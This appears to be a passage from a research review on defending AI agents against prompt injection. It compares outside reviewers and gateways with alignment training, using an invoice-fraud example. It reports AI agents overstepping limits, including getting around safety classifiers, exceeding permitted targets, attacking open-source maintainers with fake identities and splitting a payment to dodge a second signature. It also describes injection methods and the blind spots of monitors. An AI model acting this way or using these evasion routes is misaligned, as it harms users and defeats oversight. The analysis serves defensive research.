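When harmful actions are rare, even a reviewer with a low rate of wrongful blocks can block more harmless calls than harmful ones. If one call in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer with Claude Code's March rates would block about five harmless calls for every harmful one it caught. This is tolerable if the agent can try again after a block, because a wrongful block then usually leads to one more attempt instead of ending the session.

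An outside stress test was much less favourable. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in a set of 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Auto mode lets some actions through without review, such as edits to files inside the project, but even among the kinds of action the reviewer handles, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority. BestHub's account is second-hand, and the test used prompts that varied how much damage an action could do, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They suggest that performance depends heavily on how clearly the user has stated the limits.

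Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic gave the reviewer more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed.

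In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on most subscription plans, partly because it blocked 89% of the planted commands that the paid testers saw, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%. This is good evidence that the reviewer is better than a tired or inattentive person at catching such commands. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

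General-purpose filters are poor substitutes for a model trained to judge actions. On tool calls from AgentDojo, Mou and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, which screens text for harmful content, caught only 1.7% of unsafe calls. GPT-4o caught all of them, but their figures imply it flagged about 62% of the safe ones too. TS-Guard, which is trained to judge actions, caught 89.5% of unsafe calls and flagged about 7% of safe ones.

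### Misled reviewers, shared errors and delay

Critics object that a reviewing model can fall for the same kind of deception as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues confirm this, reporting that both people and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They don't expect any reviewer of this kind to offer firm guarantees.

Supporters reply that an attack now has to get past two models with different inputs. This fits the results of a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it, so almost all of that resistance came from the models themselves. The testers had developed the attacks against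 an older Claude model, not against either reviewer, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

Two models may also make the same mistakes, particularly if one company trained both. Chrome's agent and critic are both Google Gemini models, and Claude Code's reviewer is also a Claude model. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models used as evaluators can favour outputs like their own. The mistakes about consent in Claude Code may be an example, because the reviewer accepted the same loose reading of the request as the agent.

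Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate role still helps. The agent's job is to finish the task, so it has a reason to treat a restriction as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. Separating the roles addresses this difference in motive but not gaps in knowledge. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining checks that work on different principles, so that one trick doesn't defeat them all.

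There is some evidence that a second model helps. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a guard model on kinds of misbehaviour unlike those it had trained on. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard model caught 38.8% of cases. Adding two statistical detectors of unusual text or unusual model activity raised this to 44.8%, a modest improvement that still left more than half of the failures undetected.

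A reviewer also offers limited protection against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could submit a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

The extra model takes time and money. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested reviewers for agents that control robots, and the slowest made the agent take about 20 times as long. When another reviewer, EMBGuard, checked plans, the share of safe tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 45.2%, mostly because it blocked harmless instructions. Coding products save time and money by reviewing fewer actions. In a typical set of 10,000 Codex actions, OpenAI's reviewer examined 720 and rejected seven. This works only if the sandbox makes the other 9,280 safe to run unreviewed. Payments are rarer and riskier than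 file edits, so a firm could have a model review every payment and hardly notice the delay.

### Reviewing the invoice payments

Whether a reviewing model would catch the thief depends on what it receives. If it received the same inputs as Claude Code's reviewer, it would have the owner's request and the payment call but not the supplier file, even if the assistant had opened it. Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so the reviewer might block the payment because the owner never named an account. But the same reasoning would block every payment, because the owner never named the genuine suppliers' accounts either.

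A reviewer like Codex's could read the supplier file and compare the account numbers. It would also read the thief's email, which might give a believable reason for the change of account. Anthropic's response to Apollo's attacks suggests a safer way to supply the missing context. Ordinary software could look up the account and give the reviewer only the fact that it doesn't match the one on file. But a written rule could hold the payment based on that mismatch alone, so the reviewing model would add little to detection.

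Instead of stopping the whole job, the reviewer could tell the assistant to pay the other invoices, leave this one unpaid and explain the problem to the owner. The reviewer shouldn't simply substitute the old account number. That would defeat the thief, but if the supplier really had changed banks, the money might go to a closed account.

A reviewing model would be more useful against the assistant that splits a large invoice to avoid the second signature. Even if the firm has no rule about running totals, a model given the reason for requiring two signatures could flag two payments to the same supplier, each just below the limit, as a way around the requirement. It would need evidence that there was only one invoice, since two genuine invoices could produce the same pair of payments.

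Delegation is harder to review. When Claude Code hands work to another of its own agents, the reviewer checks the instruction as it goes out, because the receiving agent will treat it as the user's own. When that agent finishes, the reviewer checks everything it did. If the assistant used A2A to ask the outside bookkeeping company to change a supplier's account, the owner's reviewer could block the message, because the owner had asked only for payments. But if the message got through, the reviewer usually couldn't check what the company's agent did, because it would have no record of that work.

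## The case for alignment inside the model

The owner's reviewer has no record of what another company's agent does, but the model running that agent is involved in every step. People who favour model-internal alignment therefore argue that an outside check can't replace the model's own judgement, because the check has only part of the model's information and runs only where someone thought to install it.

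By the time the invoice assistant calls the payment tool, its input contains the owner's request, the week's emails, anything it has read in the supplier file and its own reasoning. A reviewer like the one in Claude Code receives much less, so it can't compare two account numbers that the assistant has read.

Written rules have a different gap, because they cover only the cases somebody foresaw. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, favour outside limits on agents, but concede that legitimate behaviour often depends on what an agent discovers during the task. A necessary change of plan can look much like an attacker's manipulation. In their example, a user asks an agent to process a request for a quote and email an acknowledgement to a named person, and planted text tells it to email an outside auditor too. A rule can easily block the second email, because the user named the recipient.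 But the owner of the small firm named no accounts, so a similar rule can't be drawn from the request.

A gateway also covers only the traffic that passes through it. The assistant writes to the owner as well as to tools, and if it falsely says that every account matched the file, the owner could approve the thief's payment. Training affects everything the model writes, whether it goes to a payment server, a command line or a person. How useful this is depends on how good the model's trained judgement is.

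### Ranking who may give orders

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI set out the basic method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They traced prompt injection to models that give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions, so they ranked the sources by authority. The system message, in which the developer sets up the application, comes first, followed by the user, the model's own earlier output, and finally tool output.

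A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a user asks for answers in Spanish, the assistant should switch to Spanish. If the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't proceed otherwise.

To teach the model to follow compatible instructions from different ranks, Wallace and colleagues split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They also used a second model, rewarded for confusing the first, to plant instructions in search results, and trained the first model to answer as if those instructions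 were absent.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training improved defence by 63% against attempts to extract the system message. Resistance to jailbreaks, which trick a model into harmful answers, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as hostile. That is too strict for many agents, such as one whose user asks it to complete the tasks in Alice's to-do email. The approach also doesn't address statements that aren't instructions, such as an emailed notice that a supplier has changed banks. Giving the email the lowest priority doesn't establish whether the notice is true.

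The ranking also depends on software outside the model. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes the model give more influence to text that a program has labelled as privileged. If a host passed the supplier's email to the model under the user's label, the training would help the thief. Attackers can also forge such labels inside tool output. Ye and colleagues found that the way text sounds can outweigh its label, so models seem to have learned the ranking only partly.

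### Rewarding the answer that ignores the attack

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same poisoned input, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the planted instruction. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second. Meta SecAlign, an openly available model, adds a separate place in the input format for untrusted text.

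In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that both methods rely largely on matching patterns from a fixed set of attacks. They tested this with RL-Hammer, which trains a new attacking model against each target. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Meta SecAlign resisted well at first, but the attacker's success rate eventually passed 60%.

### Learning from the agent's own failures

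The alternative that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026 trains an agent on mistakes it would itself make. It has four stages:

1. An expert model invents malicious tasks that the available tools could carry out. The researchers insert them at random positions in the tool results of recorded jobs that an agent completed correctly. The correct next action stays the same.
2. The agent in training proposes three actions at each step. Some of them obey the planted text.
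3. The expert model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives these proposals and the correct action. It writes a reflection that restates the user's goal, identifies the planted text and predicts what each action would lead to.
4. The agent learns to produce the reflection and then the correct action.

In the last stage, training minimises −log P(C | H) − log P(a | H, C), where H is the history, C is the reflection and a is the correct action. The first term trains the agent to reason about the danger, and the second trains it to choose an action that follows from that reasoning. The data came from real MCP servers and covered 402 user tasks and 38 malicious ones.

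The table gives results on AgentDojo.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.59% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Meta SecAlign | 0.95% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with self-reflection | 1.26% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.97% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with self-reflection | 1.05% | 51.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that the method preserves performance, but Qwen3-8B's task completion rate fell by nine percentage points after it was applied. The Llama agent finishes barely a quarter of its ordinary tasks and will also fail at some of the attacker's, so its low attack success rates partly reflect a lack of skill.

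The method's advantage is clearer against RL-Hammer, which ended with a 17.0% success rate on the trained Qwen3-8B. When Wang and colleagues removed the comparison with the agent's own proposals but kept the rest of the reflection, the rate rose to 65.0%. Recognising the planted text was therefore not enough, which fits Shaikh and Montaruli's observation that Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an injection and made the harmful call anyway. Switching off the agent's reasoning also raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 1.05% to 14.33%, so an operator who disables reasoning to save time would lose most of the protection.

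### Training on stated values

All three methods teach a model how to treat planted text, so they don't address the assistant that splits an invoice to avoid the second signature, where no one planted anything. For such cases, developers train the model on a broader statement of how it should behave. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model and its pre-release tests, the company trains the model toward the values in a published document called Claude's constitution. The Superego described earlier also uses written constitutions, but it applies them to the agent's plans from outside, while Anthropic's constitution is meant to shape which plans the agent makes.

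The results are encouraging but incomplete. Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution in Anthropic's automated tests. Yet when Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. As with the split invoice, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

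OpenAI built a test of this kind after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers therefore seem able to train a model to stay within its limits when no attacker is involved, at least in situations they have thought to test. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that Astra's system card also describes simulations, run by independent evaluators, in which the model attacked maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities.

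Training can also teach a model bad behavior by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that some training exercises rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials. The model then began guessing them in exercises that hadn't rewarded it. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs, but a flaw of this kind can affect every copy of a model already in use.

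Good values and resistance to injection don't always improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model tested.

### How far robustness has come

The broadest recent comparison uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which developed it with the UK and US government AI testing institutes and several model developers. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people wrote in public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic published these results in September 2026:

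| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts when it acted as an agent using tools, as MCP agents do. Most successful attacks came when the model operated a computer through its screen.

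OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 results for the three GPT-5.6 models. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 2.94–3.77% of attempts, while direct attacks by a user succeeded in only about 0.05% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's 3.77% is much lower than the 19.03% that Trajectory Labs measured for the same model in Codex without a reviewer. The two tests used different attacks, so neither number is the model's true failure rate.

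Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly over the past year. In late 2025, 4.7% of Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at the first attempt and 63% within 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some rival models reached 92%. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, and in 57.1% with safeguards on. In a similar test in September, Fable 5.1 failed in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%.

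A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the model's rate was 4.8%.

Anthropic therefore also reports tests with attacks developed against its models. In the coding and computer-use tests below, an automated attacker called Shade learned on the same scenarios it was scored on, an advantage real attackers rarely have. The browser test reuses attacks developed against an older Claude model. The safeguards are filters that inspect tool results for planted instructions. The browser test also uses the reviewing model from auto mode. All figures are for Fable 5.1.

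| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
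| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The high coding rates are weaker evidence about Fable 5.1 than they seem, because Anthropic passes a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a classifier suspects that it involves dangerous hacking. All of the stronger attacker's successes came from answers by Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. Supporters of training can fairly cite this as a case where an outside safeguard made an agent easier to hijack by sending its work to a less resistant model. But the classifier may have passed the hardest attacks to Opus 4.8, leaving Fable 5.1 with easier ones.

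A more capable model can be easier to fool. The stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against the more capable Opus 5, with safeguards off and reasoning on for both models.

### Probabilities, scale and trust

Critics mainly object that training makes bad actions less likely but doesn't rule any out. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. By contrast, a rule against payments to unknown accounts blocks all of them if every payment passes through it.

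Supporters can reply that such a guarantee, like David and colleagues' theorem, covers the rule but not the user's intention. A trained model may catch harms that no rule covers. This is a good reason to train models well, but it doesn't justify omitting a rule that someone can state exactly, as with supplier accounts.

Even a very low failure rate matters when an attacker can send the same email to thousands of inboxes. At 0.1% per attempt, a thousand emails would hijack one assistant on average, and at 3.77% they would hijack about 38. These averages may understate the danger, because an attacker can test many wordings privately and send only the best one. Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, so an email that hijacks one assistant will probably hijack many others.

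The usual reply is that outside checks fail too. Claude Code's reviewer missed 17% of the real cases in Anthropic's March test. But this is a reason to use both. If a model obeyed 1% of attacks and an independent reviewer missed 10% of the resulting actions, only 0.1% of attacks would get through. Anthropic uses both, even though its models have the lowest published attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark.

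The owner of a small firm can read a gateway's rules but can't inspect how a developer trained the assistant's model. Customers of a closed model also can't add alignment training themselves. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) sets aside instruction-hierarchy training because it requires access to the model's internals.

System cards partly fill the gap, but developers choose what to emphasise in them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the card disclosed a decline in protection against prompt injection only quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. It also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Outside testing helps, though testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled as having reasoning off in Anthropic's earlier cards had actually used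 reasoning. A firm can also test the assistant itself with poisoned invoices, which would show how the assistant behaves on those invoices but not why.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it themselves. Wang and colleagues adjusted only about 55 million added parameters to make an 8-billion-parameter model more resistant, and someone else could remove that resistance with a similarly small training run. Supporters of alignment inside the model can answer that a person who controls the computer could switch off a gateway as easily. That is true of checks on the agent's side, but a payment server that refuses unknown accounts would still refuse them, whatever model sent the request.

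### What a well-trained assistant would do

If the thief's email includes an instruction to replace the account on record, instruction-hierarchy training applies directly. The owner asked for payments, and instructions in the email carry no authority, so the assistant should ignore the instruction and pay the account in the supplier file.

A polite notice of new bank details is harder to handle, because the assistant needs facts from the emails to do its job. If the supplier really has changed banks, ignoring the notice could send money to a closed account. The kind of reasoning that self-reflection teaches would be more useful here. The assistant could compare the likely outcomes and see that the firm would lose the whole payment if the notice were false, while waiting would delay the payment by only a day or two. It could then ask the owner. This works only if the assistant opens the supplier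 file, which the owner hasn't asked it to do.

The published results don't yet justify relying on training alone to protect payments. Of the four AgentDojo task groups, banking was where both 8-billion-parameter models trained by Wang and colleagues were most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 5.56% of the time on Llama and 4.86% on Qwen. Larger commercial models resist attacks better, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The thief could exploit this with an email stating that the owner has already approved the new account.

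Training can help more with the split invoice. A model that has learned to respect the purpose of a limit would request the second signature even if the firm had never written a rule about totals. If the bookkeeping company's agent ran on such a model, it would also respect the purpose of limits inside a system that the owner's gateway can't reach. However, even if the agent's card was signed, the owner would have to trust the company about which model the agent ran on.

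## Can a check on messages see enough to judge them?

The main argument for relying on training is that an outside check has too little information. This is partly true in the invoice case, because the payment call alone gives a gateway nothing to compare the thief's account number with. The gateway could look up the genuine number, but couldn't tell whether the supplier had changed banks.

Network designers faced a similar problem in deciding which functions to give the network and which to leave to the applications using it. The standard answer, from *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), is that the network can't completely provide a function that depends on knowledge only the applications at the two ends have, though a partial version in the network may still help.

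### The end-to-end argument

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can test each packet for damage on the way, but a faulty disk, a memory error or a bug in the copying program can also corrupt the file. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's. With this check in place, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries. At MIT, programmers relied on checks between gateways, but one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to correct the files by hand from old listings.

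A format check or a signature on an MCP message resembles the packet test. It can confirm that the payment request arrived as the assistant wrote it, but the error happened earlier, when the assistant took the account number from the email.

This doesn't settle the matter in favour of training, because the model isn't one of the ends. In a payment, the ends are the owner who wants a bill paid and the supplier who should receive the money. The model is a step between them and can introduce errors. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and warn that designers must identify the ends carefully. When a supplier's bank account appears to have changed, the closest thing to an end-to-end check is a phone call to the supplier.

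Payments also differ from file transfers because a failed copy can be sent again, while money sent to a thief may be gone. A partial check before a payment is therefore worth more than the saved retries that Saltzer and colleagues had in mind. They also point out that a network that encrypts everything can stop a misbehaving program from deliberately sending readable data outside, and they treat this as a separate requirement from an application's own encryption. An outside check on an agent has a similar justification, because it doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour, though it has less information than the agent.

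*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) places each check on an agent at the point where the information the check needs first becomes available. By that standard, a gateway can enforce a ban on certain tools before the assistant has read anything, but it can compare account numbers only once the assistant proposes a payment.

### What the impossibility results prove

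Some researchers make the stronger claim that no outside filter can be good enough. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that screens prompts before they reach a model. The filter's designers can query the model but can't inspect its internals. The filter must run much faster than the model and let innocent prompts through.

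They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computing to solve, with no shortcut even with many processors. The model has time to solve them, but the filter doesn't. If the model cooperates with the attacker using cryptographic keys, the result extends to filters that can run longer than the model, as long as they can't break the cryptography.

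Another theorem covers filters on the model's output. For every model there is a second, about equally fast, whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. What counts as harmful is defined by an oracle, which represents the consequences in the world and which neither the model nor the filter can consult. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

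Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model's internals can't achieve safety, and that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. This goes further than their theorems, which establish that some models defeat every filter of the given kind, but not that any model now on sale does. They accept that their main construction may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses of this sort have become real before. In 2016 a thief used one to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it isn't evidence that training would succeed where filters fail, because the theorems don't cover training.

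The main theorem also doesn't cover a reviewing model as powerful as the agent. Ball and colleagues object that someone would have to align the reviewer, and that a firm with a trustworthy model of equal ability could use it in place of the agent. The second objection is weaker when the two models differ mainly in the input they receive. Claude Code's reviewer is useful partly because it never receives the web pages that could mislead the agent.

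Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, study filters limited by their number of queries instead of their speed. They make two main assumptions. The first is that training is "support-preserving", meaning it makes harmful answers rarer but never impossible. If P is the model before training and P′ the model after it, then P(y | x) > 0 implies P′(y | x) > 0 for every prompt x and answer y. The second is that the filter can query the trained model at most q times per prompt before it selects an answer. They argue that, if the original model ever gives harmful answers, the share of selected answers that are harmful is at least c, for some c > 0 that depends on q.

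In Dutt and colleagues' experiments, the share of harmful answers fell as the query budget grew, then levelled off. With the simplest filter on a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, it was 24% with one query, 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The drop from 12% to 9% is still a fall of a quarter, so a larger budget might have reduced the share further. The researchers labelled answers as harmful by searching for keywords and phrases, so some of the remaining harmful answers may be mislabelled. They give only sketches of their proofs.

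The bound also can't apply to a filter that is allowed to withhold every answer, because a filter that always refuses releases nothing harmful. A gateway can refuse a payment in the same way. The assumption that training never makes harmful answers impossible is as much a problem for training as for filters. Dutt and colleagues say they haven't shown that alignment is impossible.

### Why rules about actions escape these results

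Both sets of results concern text whose harm is hard to recognise. The rule about the supplier file doesn't require recognising harmful text, only checking whether the account in a payment call is in the file.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies such a gate can enforce exactly, meaning that it blocks every violation and never alters a compliant sequence of actions. The two conditions are that every violation becomes definite at a particular action, and that the gate can recognise that action from the history it keeps and the facts supplied to it. In Ray's example of an assistant that sends email and money, the gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. It can't guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it can't make the confirmation happen once the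 payment has gone out.

Exact tests can enforce only part of a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. The gate can check the recipient exactly, but deciding whether the text contains personal data takes judgement, which can be wrong. Typed rules are certain because they cover only what a program can test. They don't establish that the owner wanted the payment, and they are only as accurate as the supplier file.

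When a check has to use judgement, how well it judges depends on the information it receives. Ray took the final call from each of 123 AgentDojo task plans and made two versions with identical wording, one where the instruction came from the user and one where it came from a tool's output. A check that saw only the action could do no better than 50% at picking out the unauthorised version. When Ray supplied the source, a model with 0.5 billion parameters still scored 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56.1%, and one with 7 billion scored 96.7%. The check needed both the instruction's source, which software outside the model can record, and a reviewer capable enough to use it.

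### Secrets sent to permitted destinations

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tests what exact checks can achieve in software built around MCP, using a benchmark of 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate jobs. Liu compares ordinary connection controls with two systems that require a grant for each call, naming who may use which tool on which resource. One is a central program that manages every task, and the other combines a gateway with checks at the server.

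With no controls on execution, all 18 attacks succeeded. Connection controls, which included scans of tool descriptions and approval prompts, let 11 through when a scripted operator approved every prompt. When the operator declined every high-risk prompt, three attacks still succeeded and only 14 of the 25 legitimate jobs finished. Both grant-based systems stopped all the attacks and completed all the jobs. Liu designed the cases around the properties that the two systems enforce, so the perfect scores show that the checks work as intended, not that they cover what attackers might try. The two designs' equal results are more informative, because they show that the outcome depended on which facts the system checked before acting rather than on whether one central program did the checking.

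Liu also ran the systems on AgentDojo with live models. Without controls, DeepSeek's model carried out four of the attacker's goals. With controls, it made ten calls aimed at such goals, and the systems blocked all ten. But Liu had derived the permitted actions from the benchmark's own solutions, which a real gateway would not have. Even with those solutions, the controls blocked some harmless variations, such as a different title for a calendar entry.

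The limits appeared when an agent was allowed both to read a secret and to write to a destination. It could put the secret into an ordinary argument of a permitted call. Every fact in the grant was correct, so the call went through. The invoice assistant could similarly leak a customer's details by putting them in the reference field of a genuine payment.

Liu tested two remedies on real MCP servers. A session budget restricts what the agent may send once it has read sensitive data. A sealed reference, like the placeholders in FIDES, lets the agent pass the data on without reading it.

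| What the agent tried to do | Grant for each call | Session budget | Sealed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a secret it had just read to a permitted destination | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send a secret it already knew to a permitted web address | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
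| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

The session budget stopped more leaks only because it blocked everything sent outside. Sealed references were more precise but failed if the agent had learned the secret some other way. Neither could protect data that nobody had labelled correctly, so the weak point is the information the check receives.

### Harm made of harmless steps

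A check on single calls also misses harm that builds up over several calls, such as the large invoice split into two payments. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Qwen3-30B on a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed but the user had consented to only a limited total. The agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 failures. A guard that tracked the running total left none and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. The remedy for this kind of harm is a check that keeps track of earlier calls, as alignment contracts do with running totals.

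Pandey and colleagues also describe a violation that can't be established from the record of a single run. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In another, the same slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers eleven. The user is free at both times in both runs, so neither offer is a violation on its own. But the assistant's choice of time depends on why the user is busy, so a recipient could learn something about the reason from it.

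The policy requires any two runs with the same declared purpose and the same authorised information to disclose the same things. A single run always satisfies this, because it can only be compared with itself. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation of the policy.

The researchers asked nine models to judge the steps of such runs. Eight approved every step. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked at least one step in three of 30 trials, and in one of 30 harmless trials. When they showed the models both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the violation every time, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

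The theorem applies to any monitor of single runs, however much of the run it can read, so putting the check closer to the model doesn't avoid it. But the theorem depends on defining the violation as a difference between runs. If an assistant wrote in its recorded reasoning that it had avoided a slot because of the interview, an auditor would reasonably treat that as evidence. A designer can also prevent the leak by generating the offer from the free and busy times alone. Pandey and colleagues found no leak of this kind in 80 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the result establishes a blind spot without showing that agents often leak information this way.

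Even where memory would be enough, the record has to contain the events the check needs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules, such as "no deletion without earlier approval", to recorded runs. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which ordinary-looking calls combine to cause harm, and 70.1% of successful attacks on AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs, including 79.2% of those in banking. The recordings rarely included approvals, so the rules mostly just flagged every risky type of action.

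Rules that used the origin of data did better, but attackers could also write to the record. One planted line defeated a simple origin check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it fixed this weakness without reducing detection or adding false alarms. For the invoices, the stricter check would accept only an account number that came from the supplier file, while the simple check would accept any number that had appeared earlier in the session, including the thief's.

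### Actions outside the protocol

All these checks depend on the action appearing in a message. Coding agents often act by running a command or a script, and a single command can read files, change them and contact other computers. A gateway might receive only a request to run a named script, with no sign that the script makes a payment.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) moves the check to the operating system. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the requests the command makes to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. It then applies the policy to what the command did and either keeps or discards the results. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because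 the file now carries the inventory's label. A check on the command's text alone could not tell the two uploads apart.

On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of legitimate runs. The scope excludes work done by programs Tether can't trace, such as a separate database, though it can detect and block contact with them. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about where data flows, which probably include an agent writing a deliberate flaw into code it was asked to edit. Operating system records therefore show more of what the agent did than MCP messages do, but they are no better evidence of whether the user wanted it. Agents may also find channels that nobody thought to monitor.

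### What would settle the question

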